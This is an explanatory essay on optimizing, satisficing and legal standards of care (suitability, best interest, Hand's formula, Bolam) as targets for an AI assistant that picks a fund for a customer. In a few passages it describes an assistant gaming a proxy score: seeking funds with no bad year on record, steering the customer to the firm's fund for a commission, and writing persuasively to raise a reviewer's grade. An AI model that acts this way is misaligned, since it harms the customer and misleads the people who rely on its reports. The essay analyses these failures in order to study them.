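# Optimizing and satisficing standards of care as targets for AI behaviour

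## What do optimizing, satisficing and a standard of care mean?

The designers of an AI system that acts for someone can tell it to find the best outcome available, which is optimizing, or one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon named satisficing. Lawyers faced a version of this choice long before software existed. Courts and regulators have to decide how well a doctor, a trustee, a driver or a financial adviser must act for other people, and they usually set a standard of care, the level of conduct the law uses to judge whether someone acted properly. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, face the same choice when they design those systems. They use the term mild optimization for any design that improves on a starting behaviour without maximizing a score.

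### An assistant chooses a fund

Suppose a customer has $60,000 that she wants to spend on a home in three years. She asks a brokerage firm's AI assistant to choose a fund for the money until then. The assistant scores each fund by its projected yearly return after fees. The score doesn't account for how much the fund can lose in a bad year or when she needs the money.

| Fund | Score (projected yearly return) | Loss in a bad year | Choices by human advisers for 1,000 similar customers |
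|---|---|---|---|
| Money-market fund | 3% | 0% | 400 |
| Short-term bond fund | 4.5% | 3% | 500 |
| The brokerage's own bond fund | 4.1% | 3% | 30 |
| Balanced fund | 5.5% | 15% | 60 |
| World stock fund | 7% | 35% | 9 |
| Leveraged technology fund | 12% | 70% | 1 |

If told to find the best fund, the assistant picks the leveraged technology fund, which borrows money to enlarge its bets, because its expected score of 12% is the highest on the list. In a bad year, her $60,000 becomes $18,000. An agent that picks the option with the highest expected score is called a maximizer.

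An instruction to find a fund that is good enough needs a minimum return, which the designers might set at 4%. An agent that accepts any option whose score reaches a set level is a satisficer, and that level is its aspiration level. Five of the six funds reach 4%, and they make up the acceptable set. The instruction doesn't determine which of these the assistant will choose. If it takes the first acceptable fund it reads, it will choose the balanced fund from an alphabetical list. If the list is sorted from highest return to lowest, it will choose the leveraged fund, which the maximizer also chose.

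An assistant that must find a fund that a careful adviser could defend has to use information beyond the score. A careful adviser asks when the customer needs the money, learns that it is in three years, and rules out funds that hold a lot of stock. That leaves the two bond funds and the money-market fund, which the satisficer had rejected for scoring only 3%.

The customer's true objective is to have her deposit intact in three years, with some growth if she can have it safely, whether or not anyone has written this down. The projected return is the proxy objective, the measurable score the assistant is given instead. Any difference between the two is a misspecification. Here, the projection leaves out the possibility of a bad year. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in a way that lowers or ignores the true objective. Choosing the leveraged fund already fits that definition, but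 there are more blatant forms. If the projection is based on each fund's own past returns, a fund that opened just after a crash will have no bad year in its record. An assistant that seeks out such funds will report excellent scores without increasing anyone's actual returns.

The last column of the table gives a base distribution, which is a reference set of options with a probability for each. Here it comes from the choices human advisers made for customers like her. The short-term bond fund has a probability of 0.5 and the leveraged fund 0.001. Some designs use such a distribution directly. A quantilizer, for example, draws at random from its better-scoring part.

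Three questions about these targets matter for anyone building or regulating such an assistant: which target is safer to give it, how the results differ when the objective is wrong (as it is here), and which target people want. The target people want may well differ from the safer one, since a customer could sincerely ask for the best fund and still be better off with an assistant that does not search for it.

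### Simon's satisficing

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) lists what the standard economic theory of rational choice requires of a person. The chooser must attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and know either the outcome of each action or the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could, in any situation of real complexity.

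The proposed replacement uses only two values instead of a fine scale. The value V(s) of an outcome s is 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is unsatisfactory, and the aspiration level is the boundary between the two. The agent first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set. If it finds one, a satisfactory outcome is certain, and the agent hasn't needed probabilities. Such an action may not exist, or there may be more than one.

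Simon's example was a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable sale price. One objection is that a rule that treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory ignores the owner's preference for the higher one. One of Simon's replies was that the owner seldom has both offers at once, because offers come one after another and the owner must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon used chess to illustrate how much work is saved by accepting a satisfactory option. Sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two test positions.

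In the 1955 model, the aspiration level can also have several parts. Someone comparing jobs may set one minimum for salary and another for climate, and accept only a job that meets both, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. If the designers of the fund assistant had asked for a return of at least 4% and a bad-year loss of at most 5%, only the two bond funds would have passed. But someone would have had to think of the loss to set that limit, and then the original score would have included it too. The aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so an agent with impossible standards eventually lowers them and finds something. Among several satisfactory options, the agent takes the first it examines.

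A 1956 companion paper introduced the word "satisfice", along with a very simple imaginary animal. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, a psychology paper, describes the animal as having the sole goal of eating, a limited capacity for storage, and a minimum amount of energy it needs to survive. It searches for food until its energy passes that minimum, and then it rests.

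A satisficer need not be cautious. The philosopher Byron, in the *Introduction* to the 2004 essay collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, describes a day at the races with three choices: no bet, $10 on a horse at 4 to 1, or $10 on a long shot at 24 to 1. The bettor would be satisfied with winning more than $100, and also with losing the stake, because that at least means having had a chance. Not betting or winning only $50 would be unsatisfactory. Simon's rule then picks the long shot because it is the only choice whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, even though it has the lowest expected value of the three. How cautious a satisficer is depends on where it sets the threshold for "satisfactory" and what it applies that threshold to.

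### A cheaper search or a different goal

People who say that an agent should settle for enough can mean two things, and for AI the difference is large.

In one sense, satisficing is a sensible way to save effort. The appendix to Simon's 1955 paper shows that settling can also result from maximizing. Suppose a house owner gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and knows that a dealer will pay $14,000 on the third day. On day two, the owner should refuse anything below $14,000 and wait for the dealer. An owner who reaches day two will then get $14,000, $15,000 or $18,000, for an average of about $15,667, so the owner should refuse anything below that on day one. Simon shows more generally that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the owner can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and choosing well afterwards. An owner who follows this rule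 behaves like a satisficer by taking the first offer above a threshold, but sets the threshold by maximizing the expected sale price.

Many economists took satisficing to be a form of optimizing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a popular view on which people of limited ability still maximize, once the theorist counts the costs of time and thought among the constraints. *Embodied Heuristics* objects that Simon never meant this, and his 1955 paper supports the objection. Calculating the best acceptance price takes nearly complete knowledge of future offers, which Simon argued people do not have. They instead start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in. Still, the difference is not enormous. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), allowed that in the long run a moving aspiration level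 might lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs included. Simon had also written of people who "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize".

The other meaning of satisficing is aiming for what is good enough, even if looking further took no effort. In *Two Views of Satisficing*, Slote (2004) calls the effort-saving view the instrumental conception. He describes the alternative, that settling for less than the best can be rational in itself, as decidedly the minority view.

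The two kinds of satisficing lead to different choices when an assistant is given all six funds with their scores already worked out. An assistant that satisfices only to save effort now has no reason to stop at 4%, so it takes the leveraged fund. If 4% is the goal itself, the assistant still treats all five funds that meet it as acceptable. Software can score a list of funds in well under a second, so instrumental satisficing fades as systems get faster, and soonest in the most capable ones. Anyone who hopes that an aspiration level will restrain an AI system must therefore have the minority view in mind, or something close to it.

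The minority view, that it can be rational to choose a satisfactory option over a better one when both are in view, is hard to defend. Byron reports that Slote argues for it by analogy with morality, which does not always require the best possible act. A heroic rescue goes beyond duty, and perhaps choosing the very best option goes beyond what reason requires. But consider someone who prefers Zinfandel to Shiraz, has both to hand, and opens the Shiraz because it is satisfactory. If the preference already sums up all of this person's reasons, it is hard to see what reason there could be to choose the Shiraz. *We Are Optimizers* calls the case for genuine satisficing "moribund" when all the options are in view. Some defenders appeal instead to moderation as a virtue, but Byron reports David Schmidtz's reply that satisficing need not be moderate, since a satisficer may find three dozen cookies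 a satisfactory serving.

The wine objection is strong against a person choosing by their own preferences but much weaker against an AI system choosing by a score. It assumes that the ranking contains all the reasons, and a proxy objective by definition may leave some out. The customer has an excellent reason to refuse the fund that scores 12%, but that reason is missing from the score. A designer can therefore want an assistant that stops at enough, even when searching further takes no effort, for the ordinary instrumental purpose of doing better by the true objective. However, the satisficer that stopped at the leveraged fund gives reason to doubt that stopping at enough on a faulty score really protects the customer.

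### The level below which conduct is blameworthy

Law adds a third idea, which at first resembles an aspiration level. Byron describes a threshold of duty below which people do wrong and above which they do something admirable that nobody could have demanded. Reasonable care, which negligence law expects of a reasonable person in the circumstances, is usually understood this way. An adviser who never asks when the customer needs the money has failed in a duty and may have to pay for the loss, whereas spending ten extra hours to find a bond fund with slightly lower fees is a kindness to the customer.

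Simon's house owner chooses an aspiration level and can lower it after a bad week. Advisers do not set their own legal standard, and it does not drop when one of them finds the work hard. The legal standard also applies mainly to conduct, while Simon's aspiration level applies to results. If the short-term bond fund has its bad year and the customer loses $1,800, the careful adviser has still done nothing wrong. If an adviser puts her into the leveraged fund without asking her any questions, the advice is careless even if the fund doubles.

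Some standards of care demand more than others. A suitability standard requires an adviser to recommend only what reasonably fits the customer. A best-interest standard, such as the one in the US broker rule Regulation Best Interest, requires the adviser to act in the customer's best interest, which sounds more like an instruction to optimize.

A duty of loyalty is separate from the standard of care, and raising one does little to secure the other. The standard of care sets how well the adviser must act, while the duty of loyalty forbids the adviser to put their own interests, or a third party's, ahead of those of the person they serve. Suppose the brokerage earns a commission only on its own bond fund. That fund carries the same risk as the ordinary short-term bond fund but returns 4.1% instead of 4.5%, a difference of $240 a year on her $60,000. It reaches the 4% aspiration level, and a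 careful adviser might be able to defend choosing it. But an assistant that steers her there for the sake of the commission has been disloyal. Conversely, an assistant that has no commission at stake and works only for her can still put her money into the leveraged fund because nobody told it about bad years.

### Judging a choice and making one

A standard for judging decisions is not always a good instruction for making them. Even if the law will judge the assistant by what a careful adviser would have done, its designers shouldn't necessarily tell it to aim at that. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry distinguishes a normative theory, which supplies the standard for evaluating a decision, from a prescriptive one, which recommends how to decide. Its example is arithmetic. Peano's axioms, a short list of rules from which the arithmetic of whole numbers follows, are the standard for whether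 a sum is right, but no one would teach children to add by giving them the axioms. A good method for children also differs from a good method for adults, even though the standard is the same for both.

The separation works for every target in the fund case. Byron notes that defenders of maximizing often present it as an ideal for grading choices, which are rational to the extent that they come close to it. Someone can hold that view and still advise people to take the first decent offer. In his Nobel lecture, Simon similarly distinguished theories of how to decide from theories of what to decide. A court could likewise hold an assistant to reasonable care while the assistant maximizes, say by seeking the highest return among funds that cannot lose more than 5% in a year. The assistant would choose the short-term bond fund, which would meet the court's standard.

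Turning the standard into the goal can also make it a less reliable test of the advice. Suppose the designers do tell the assistant to aim for defensible advice, and have a reviewer grade the written record of each recommendation. The grade is now a proxy objective, which the assistant can raise by asking the customer better questions or just by writing more persuasively about the leveraged fund in the record.

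## Does a best-interest duty require the best option?

The US rule that brokers must act in a client's best interest does not require them to recommend the best option, so recommending the second-best fund does not by itself break the law. The rule is still stricter than the older one, under which a broker only had to recommend something suitable. Philosophers and bioethicists have similarly debated whether parents, doctors and judges, who are also supposed to act in a child's best interests, must choose the best option for the child.

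### From suitability to best interest

The older standard comes from FINRA, the self-regulatory body that writes conduct rules for US brokers. Under FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is suitable for the customer. The broker must use reasonable diligence to learn about the customer, including their age, finances, other investments, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. Asking the customer usually meets this requirement, according to FINRA's guidance, but if the customer declines to answer, the broker may not assume the missing information.

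The suitability rule defines a set of acceptable products, but its text doesn't require the broker to rank them, so a broker with five suitable funds to sell may recommend the worst one. Some cases read more into the rule and held that recommendations must be "consistent with" the customer's best interests. One commenter complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, that FINRA rarely enforced this reading. When it did, the broker had usually sold the wrong share class of a mutual fund, meaning a version of the same fund with different fees.

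The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) set a stricter standard for recommendations to retail customers. A broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without placing the broker's own interest ahead of the customer's. To comply, the broker must meet four obligations, covering disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance procedures. The Care Obligation, which governs the quality of the advice, requires "reasonable diligence, care, and skill" in three tasks, each building on a part of the suitability rule.

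| What the broker must judge | Suitability | Care Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Understand its risks and rewards, and reasonably believe it suits at least some investors | Understand its risks, rewards and costs, and reasonably believe it could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers |
| The match with this customer | Reasonably believe it suits this customer | Reasonably believe it is in this customer's best interest and does not place the broker's interest ahead |
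| A series of trades | Reasonably believe the trades are not excessive and unsuitable when taken together | Reasonably believe the trades are not excessive, are in the customer's best interest together, and do not place the broker's interest ahead |

The SEC listed what its best-interest rule added to the suitability standard. The text of the rule now includes costs and the ban on placing the broker's interest ahead of the customer's. The test for a series of trades also applies to brokers who do not control the customer's account, though FINRA's current text no longer requires control either. The most important addition for the meaning of "best" is in the SEC's explanation of the rule, where the SEC says a broker should generally consider "reasonably available alternatives" before deciding that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest. The suitability standard did not necessarily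 require this comparison.

FINRA amended its suitability rule in 2020 so that it no longer applies to recommendations that Regulation Best Interest covers. The rule still applies to other recommendations, such as those made to institutions.

### How far the adviser has to look

The SEC declined to define "best interest" in the rule. A majority of its Investor Advisory Committee had wanted brokers to recommend what they reasonably believe are the best available options for the investor, though the committee accepted that there would often be no single best option. The final rule does not include that wording. The SEC explained that brokers do not have to recommend the single "best" of all possible alternatives, partly because several options may each be in the customer's best interest.

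The other reasons are practical. Morgan Stanley told the SEC that it offered retail customers about 300 mutual funds in the large-company category alone. The SEC reasoned that representatives who had to be familiar with every product their firm sold might not properly understand any of them, and that firms might respond by offering customers fewer products. A firm may therefore limit the alternatives its representatives consider, if it has a reasonable process for doing so. It does not have to look at products it doesn't sell.

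The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations says advisers should start with a broad range of investments that fit the customer's profile and narrow it down. They should do this before choosing what to recommend, since a comparison made afterwards can only defend the choice. An adviser who has settled on one mutual fund and compares only its share classes has probably not done enough. The bulletin has no legal force, but it shows what the SEC's staff expect to find when they examine a firm.

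The adviser must always compare costs, but can't satisfy the duty just by picking the cheapest product. A customer may have good reason to pay more for easier withdrawals or a guarantee. When two securities are identical except for cost, the customer gets nothing for the extra money, and the SEC said in its 2018 proposal that recommending the more expensive one would breach the duty.

Some investment firms have faced regulatory action for failing to consider alternatives. O.N. Investment Management settled a case with the SEC in 2022 after it bought money-market funds for clients without considering readily available funds with lower fees. The funds it bought generally resulted in payments to the firm or its affiliate. The SEC did not need to identify one correct fund to show that the firm had failed in its duty of care. As an investment adviser, the firm was under a fiduciary duty that is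 separate from the best-interest duty, but SEC staff believe the two duties generally lead to substantially similar results.

A firm with a short menu has an easier comparison to make, but the short menu does not justify recommending a product that doesn't fit the customer. The SEC says that if none of the available products fits the customer's profile, a broker cannot reasonably believe that the best of them is in the customer's best interest. According to the staff bulletin, even the "most appropriate" item on a limited menu may fail the standard, in which case the adviser should recommend nothing from that menu.

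The duty therefore requires an adviser to compare a limited range of options and sets a fixed minimum standard for any recommendation. Regulators judge both by what the adviser knew, or could have learned with reasonable diligence, at the time of the advice, so a later loss does not prove a breach. The adviser does not have to find the best option, as a maximizer would. But unlike Simon's satisficer, the adviser has to compare some alternatives even after finding an acceptable one, and cannot lower the minimum standard when the available options are poor.

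The comparison is the weak point because the firm decides which alternatives its advisers consider, and a narrow list makes its own products look better. The SEC requires the firm to use a reasonable process for drawing up the list and to disclose any material limits on what it recommends. Disclosure helps only customers who read it and know what else is on the market. The floor protects other customers from bad products but not from mediocre ones.

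### The six funds under both standards

Suppose the brokerage recommends the fund its AI assistant chose. The customer needs her money in three years, so she has little room for losses. Because she is a retail customer, Regulation Best Interest would govern the recommendation today, but the older test is still useful for comparison.

| Fund | Loss on $60,000 in a bad year | Suitable? | In her best interest? |
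|---|---|---|---|
| Money-market fund | None | Yes | Yes |
| Short-term bond fund | $1,800 | Yes | Yes, if she can accept the possible loss |
| The brokerage's own bond fund | $1,800 | Yes | No, if the firm also sells the short-term bond fund |
| Balanced fund | $9,000 | Probably not | No |
| World stock fund | $21,000 | No | No |
| Leveraged technology fund | $42,000 | No | No |

The three riskiest funds fail both tests because they do not match her profile. The balanced fund comes closest to passing, and a broker might be able to defend it as suitable if she said she could put off buying a home for several years after a bad market. The leveraged fund could pass the first part of the suitability rule, which requires only that a product suit some investors, but it fails the part about this customer. Both regulators have singled out leveraged exchange-traded funds that reset daily, which may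 be unsuitable for anyone who plans to hold them longer than one trading session.

The two standards give different answers only for the brokerage's own bond fund. It is as risky as the ordinary short-term bond fund but earns her $240 a year less. Taken by itself, it is a suitable place for a house deposit, but an adviser who compares the two funds has no reason to recommend it unless it has some other feature the client needs. Recommending it for the commission would also place the firm's interest ahead of hers. Under the older standard, someone could object to that motive by citing the cases about best interests, but not the text of the suitability rule.

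The best-interest standard does not determine whether to recommend the money-market fund or the short-term bond fund. The bond fund is projected to earn the client about $900 more a year, but she could lose $1,800 in a bad year. Someone who has just enough for the deposit might refuse that risk, while someone with other savings might accept it. An adviser who has asked her about the risk and compared the two funds could reasonably recommend either. A designer who wants the assistant to return one fund therefore needs another way to choose.

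Some of these answers depend on which products the brokerage sells. If it sold only its own products, the ordinary bond fund would no longer be an alternative. The brokerage could then recommend its own bond fund, provided that it disclosed the limited range of products and had policies to keep that limit from leading it to put its interests ahead of hers. But if it sold only the balanced, stock and leveraged funds, it could not recommend the balanced fund merely because it was the least bad of the three.

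A more basic problem is that the assistant's score leaves out bad-year losses. Both standards require whoever makes a recommendation to understand the product's risks, and a broker who lacks that understanding breaks the rule even if the product is good. The assistant could pick the money-market fund by luck, and the recommendation would still be improper unless someone at the brokerage had examined the risks that the assistant ignored. According to the staff bulletin, a financial professional can't rely solely on the firm's list of approved investments to meet this requirement.

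### The best interests of a child

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* calls it implausible to read this as a duty to promote the child's good as far as possible. A care agency with hundreds of children cannot do as much as possible for each of them, and a parent who did everything possible for one child would have nothing left for the others. A more modest reading requires only what is good enough.

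The same question arises about what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's right to an open future. Feinberg sometimes wrote that education should leave a child with as many opportunities as possible. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro objected that some fulfilling lives are available only to people who give up other options early. A gifted child who trains intensively as a musician may lose the chance of several other careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a child who never learns to play all the instruments of the orchestra has hardly been harmed, and it suggests aiming for enough autonomy to make reasonable choices. In AI terms, the number of open options is a proxy objective. It goes along with a good life up to a point, but maximizing it may require sacrificing that life.

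The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster (1987) made a more radical case in *Solomonic Judgments*, arguing "against the best interest of the child" as a way to settle custody disputes. He restated the argument that year in a pair of lectures, *Taming Chance*. The argument began with a colleague's suggestion, at a seminar in Oslo, that divorcing parents could toss a coin for custody.

Elster first argues that there is often no answer to find. Sometimes evidence of neglect, abuse or a psychiatric disorder makes one parent clearly unfit. In most other cases, a judge cannot establish the probabilities and value judgments needed to show that the child would be better off with one parent than with the other. The legal scholar Robert Mnookin had argued earlier that the best-interests standard is indeterminate, and he later described this as the most fundamental claim of that work (Mnookin 2014).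 It is hard to predict how a child's life will go, and people also disagree about what makes a life go well, which better predictions would not settle.

The second argument, which Elster considers more decisive, holds even if a court could identify the better parent. Doing so takes a long legal fight, which makes the parents more hostile to each other and so harms the child. Trying to determine the child's best interest can therefore damage that interest. A coin toss is quick and spares the child the fight. Elster leaves out the burdens on the parents and the courts because he thinks they should not stand in the way of doing what is best for the child.

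Elster generalizes this to choices among candidates who all meet a minimum standard. If finding out which of them is best would not be worth it, they are "equally good as far as one knows or would want to know", and one might as well choose at random. A parent who loses a coin toss may feel entitled to a detailed evaluation. Elster replies that parents have a right to equal concern and respect, which a fair lottery gives them.

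Critics found the proposal callous and an evasion of responsibility towards children. Much of Elster's case depends on facts about custody hearings. The goal is still to do well by the child, and tossing a coin serves that goal only because investigating further does harm. A fund assistant harms nobody by comparing six funds, so the second argument gives it no reason to stop early. The first argument still applies, because no amount of computing will show that $900 a year is worth the chance of losing $1,800 if the customer has not decided whether it is.

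### Replies, and a harm threshold

The law can still serve children's interests when the best option in a single case is indeterminate. Lawmakers can adopt a simple custody rule because it is good for children on the whole, and judges can then apply it without asking what would be best in each case. Elster's coin toss is one such rule, and the argument for it rests on its effects on the child.

The philosopher Loretta Kopelman defended the best-interests standard in 1997 by separating three uses of it. As a threshold, it marks the point at which the state may step in, for example when parents neglect a child. As an ideal, it gives policy a goal that nobody can be expected to reach every time. As a standard of reasonableness, it requires a choice that reasonable people would accept in the circumstances. The complaint that the standard demands too much applies only to the ideal, and only when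 someone mistakes the ideal for a strict duty. The indeterminacy objection is also weaker against a standard of reasonableness, which can accept more than one answer. The SEC's rule has a similar structure, with a floor that works like a threshold and a comparison that need only be reasonable.

Another complaint is that the standard ignores everyone except the child. Some defenders accept this, at least partly. *The best available parent*, for example, argues that the right to be a parent should depend on what is good for the child, because it is wrong to sacrifice a child's interests to an adult's interest in raising children. The paper softens this position by arguing that a newborn's relationship with the mother who carried it often deserves protection.

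Douglas Diekema, a paediatrician and bioethicist, argued for a different threshold in a 2004 paper on parents who refuse medical treatment for a child. He held that the state should overrule them only when the refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm, not whenever another choice would have been better. Under this threshold, the state should overrule parents who refuse insulin for a child with type 1 diabetes, because the child will die without it, but not parents who turn down a slightly more effective asthma inhaler.

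In *The Harm Principle Cannot Replace the Best Interest Standard*, Bester grants that supporters of a harm threshold have pointed out real difficulties but finds serious defects in their proposal. In *Best Interest, Harm, God's Will, Parental Discretion, or Utility*, Lantos notes that both camps believe children have moral claims that others must protect, but disagree about how to determine and weigh children's interests. Lantos doubts that any single principle will settle every case, and thinks this matters less than the two sides suppose.

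Much of the dispute eases once it is clear who is using the standard. A harm threshold is a plausible test for a court deciding whether to override a family, because overriding a family is itself harmful. It is a poor guide for a doctor whom the parents have asked for advice, because it treats all options that avoid serious harm alike, even when some are plainly worse. The fund assistant is in the doctor's position. Under a harm threshold, it could recommend the brokerage's own bond fund because losing $240 a year is not a serious harm, even though the customer would have kept that money if the assistant had compared two funds.

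## Is reasonable care a minimum or an optimum?

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in their position. If a driver hits a cyclist, the court asks whether a reasonable person would have braked sooner, and it mostly ignores how skilled this driver is. In the United States a jury often decides, with little guidance on what "reasonable" means.

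Reasonable care is a minimum in the sense that people who meet it owe nothing, even if more care would have prevented the accident. Scholars disagree about where the law sets that minimum. Many economists put it at the level of care that minimizes total cost to society, so the minimum is itself an optimum. Others think it is the level of care that people can accept from one another, which may be well below the best possible care or, in some cases, above the level that minimizes cost.

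### Learned Hand's formula

Economists' favourite case is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, had to decide who should pay for a sunken barge. In January 1944 the barge, the Anna C, broke away from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted its lines carelessly. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

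Judge Learned Hand wrote that no general rule could settle when an attendant may leave a barge, because the owner's duty depends on three variables. They are the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He used it to explain why the duty varies, since a storm or a crowded harbour makes an accident more likely. He also considered the burden of keeping someone aboard. The barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse. It left open whether someone had to be aboard at night, and thought that custom might settle the question. The owner had to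 bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

Suppose the brokerage's AI assistant puts one customer in 100 into a fund that loses $20,000 the customer cannot spare, and that asking every customer when they will need the money would prevent this. In the formula, P is 0.01 and L is $20,000, so the expected loss is $200 per customer. If asking costs $5 per customer, B is far below P × L, and the firm is negligent if it does not ask.

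Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, and a firm can usually add another. The economic reading, which the legal scholar Richard Posner set out in a 1972 article, therefore applies the formula to one additional precaution at a time.

| Care taken | Cost of care per customer | Chance of a bad recommendation | Expected loss per customer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $200 | $200 |
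| Ask when she needs the money | $5 | 0.4% | $80 | $85 |
| Also ask about savings and tolerance for loss | $20 | 0.2% | $40 | $60 |
| Also have a human adviser review the advice | $70 | 0.1% | $20 | $90 |

The first question costs $5 and prevents $120 of expected loss. The further questions cost another $15 and prevent $40. Human review costs another $50 and prevents only $20, so the firm does not owe it. Due care is the third row, where the total cost is lowest. In general, if care at level x costs B(x) and leaves a probability P(x) of an accident with loss L, the total cost is B(x) + P(x)L, which is lowest where one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss, or B′(x) = −P′(x)L. Each step has to be tested separately because all the precautions together cost $70 and prevent $180, so someone who tested them as a single package would wrongly conclude that the firm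 owes human review too.

This reading also predicts what a self-interested firm will do. If it asks only the first question, it spends $5 and can expect to pay $80 in damages. If it asks all of them, it spends $20 and owes nothing for the mistakes that remain, although one customer in 500 still loses $20,000. Human review would cost it $70. The firm therefore stops at the third row even if it doesn't care about its customers. Like Simon's house owner, it stops at a threshold that comes from maximizing, but here the court does the maximizing and the firm only has to meet the threshold.

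### A threshold of acceptable conduct

The calculation adds the firm's savings to the customer's losses as if they belonged to the same person. The legal philosopher Gregory Keating objects to this by separating the reasonable from the rational. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) places him among the theorists for whom reasonable care reflects reciprocity between people who expose each other to risk. A customer may be rational to skip a $50 review and risk her own $20,000, but a firm that skips the review to save its own $50 is risking her money and needs a justification that she could accept. There may be one, for instance if the review would raise her fees by more than it is worth to her, but the total in the last column does not provide it.

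Benjamin Zipursky, another critic of the economic reading, argues that reasonable care is more ordinary than either the formula or an ideal would suggest. Due care lies between gross negligence and the highest degree of diligence. In a passage quoted in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia 2018), he denies that the test is "what would have been best to do" or whether the defendant took every last precaution. He also points out that US jury instructions refer to ordinary care and to a reasonably careful or prudent person, and don't mention Hand's formula. The American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as primary factors, but it doesn't adopt Hand's inequality.

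This is good evidence about what jurors hear, but weaker evidence against the economic reading as an account of results, because jurors could end up near the cost-minimizing level of care without calculating it. "Ordinary" care also does not mean average care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Hand's court held tug owners liable for failing to equip their tugs with working radios, which would have picked up storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

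English law gave professional custom much more weight in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam had broken both hip sockets during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctor had given him no muscle relaxant, and staff had steadied him but not held him down. Doctors disagreed about both precautions, partly because relaxants carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of practitioners skilled in that field accepts the practice as proper, even if others reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

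*Bolam* is the closest of these legal tests to a satisficer's acceptable set. Two incompatible treatments can both pass the test, and the court does not have to say which is better. But professional judgment determines which treatments are acceptable, whereas a satisficer would use a score. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court may reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

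In the fund example, advisers who chose either the money-market fund or the short-term bond fund would probably pass a *Bolam* test. It is less clear whether the 60 in 1,000 who chose the balanced fund would pass. *Bolam* sets no minimum number for a responsible body, so they could pass despite being few, but they would need a defensible reason for taking that much risk with a house deposit.

### Where ordinary people put the line

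Jurors often apply the standard, so it matters what they take "reasonable" to mean. In three online experiments, Tobia tested whether the amount people consider reasonable is the average, the ideal, or something between the two. The method came from cognitive scientists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who had found that people's idea of a "normal" amount of something usually falls between the average and the ideal.

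| Experiment | Participants | Quantities judged | Asked to think as jurors? | Reasonable amount between average and ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 20 everyday ones, such as calories eaten in a day | No | 17 of 20 |
| 2 | 59 | The same 20 | Yes | 18 of 20 |
| 3 | 217, in four groups | 13 from legal settings, such as days taken to accept a contract | One group no, one group yes | 11 of 13 in each group |

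In the first two experiments, Tobia compared the answers with averages and ideals that Bear and Knobe had already collected. In the third, separate groups estimated the average, the ideal, the reasonable and the legally reasonable amount. Participants estimated that criminal defendants wait 17 weeks for trial on average, and they put the ideal wait at 7 weeks and the legally reasonable wait at 10. If the reasonable amount were equally likely to fall below both the average and the ideal, between them, or above both, it would fall between them about a third of the time.

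In most conditions, the judged average and the judged ideal each helped to predict the reasonable amount. The exception was the group in the third experiment that got no legal instructions, where the average missed the study's strict threshold for statistical significance and a model using both was only slightly better than one using the ideal alone. The group told to think as jurors used both, but gave more weight to the ideal (0.65, against 0.36 for the average).

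So people tend to put the reasonable amount between the average and the ideal, at least for quantities like these. But the analysis used group means, and a group in which some people answer with the average and others with the ideal would also have a mean between the two. An economist could also accept the result but explain it differently. Seven weeks may be the ideal wait if courtrooms cost nothing, and ten weeks the best wait once someone has to pay for them.

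An experiment in Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021) bears on the economist's explanation because it gave participants the costs directly. Jaeger asked 99 US residents to judge whether defendants in accident cases were negligent. Some read that 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken the missing precaution, and others read that 10% would have. Jaeger also varied whether the precaution was worth its cost under Hand's formula. What other people would have done affected the verdicts, but the cost information had no effect. A second study, which made the two kinds of information similar in strength, gave the same result. The instructions defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which may have pushed participants towards custom, but Tobia and colleagues note in Jaeger's defence that real jury instructions use similar wording.

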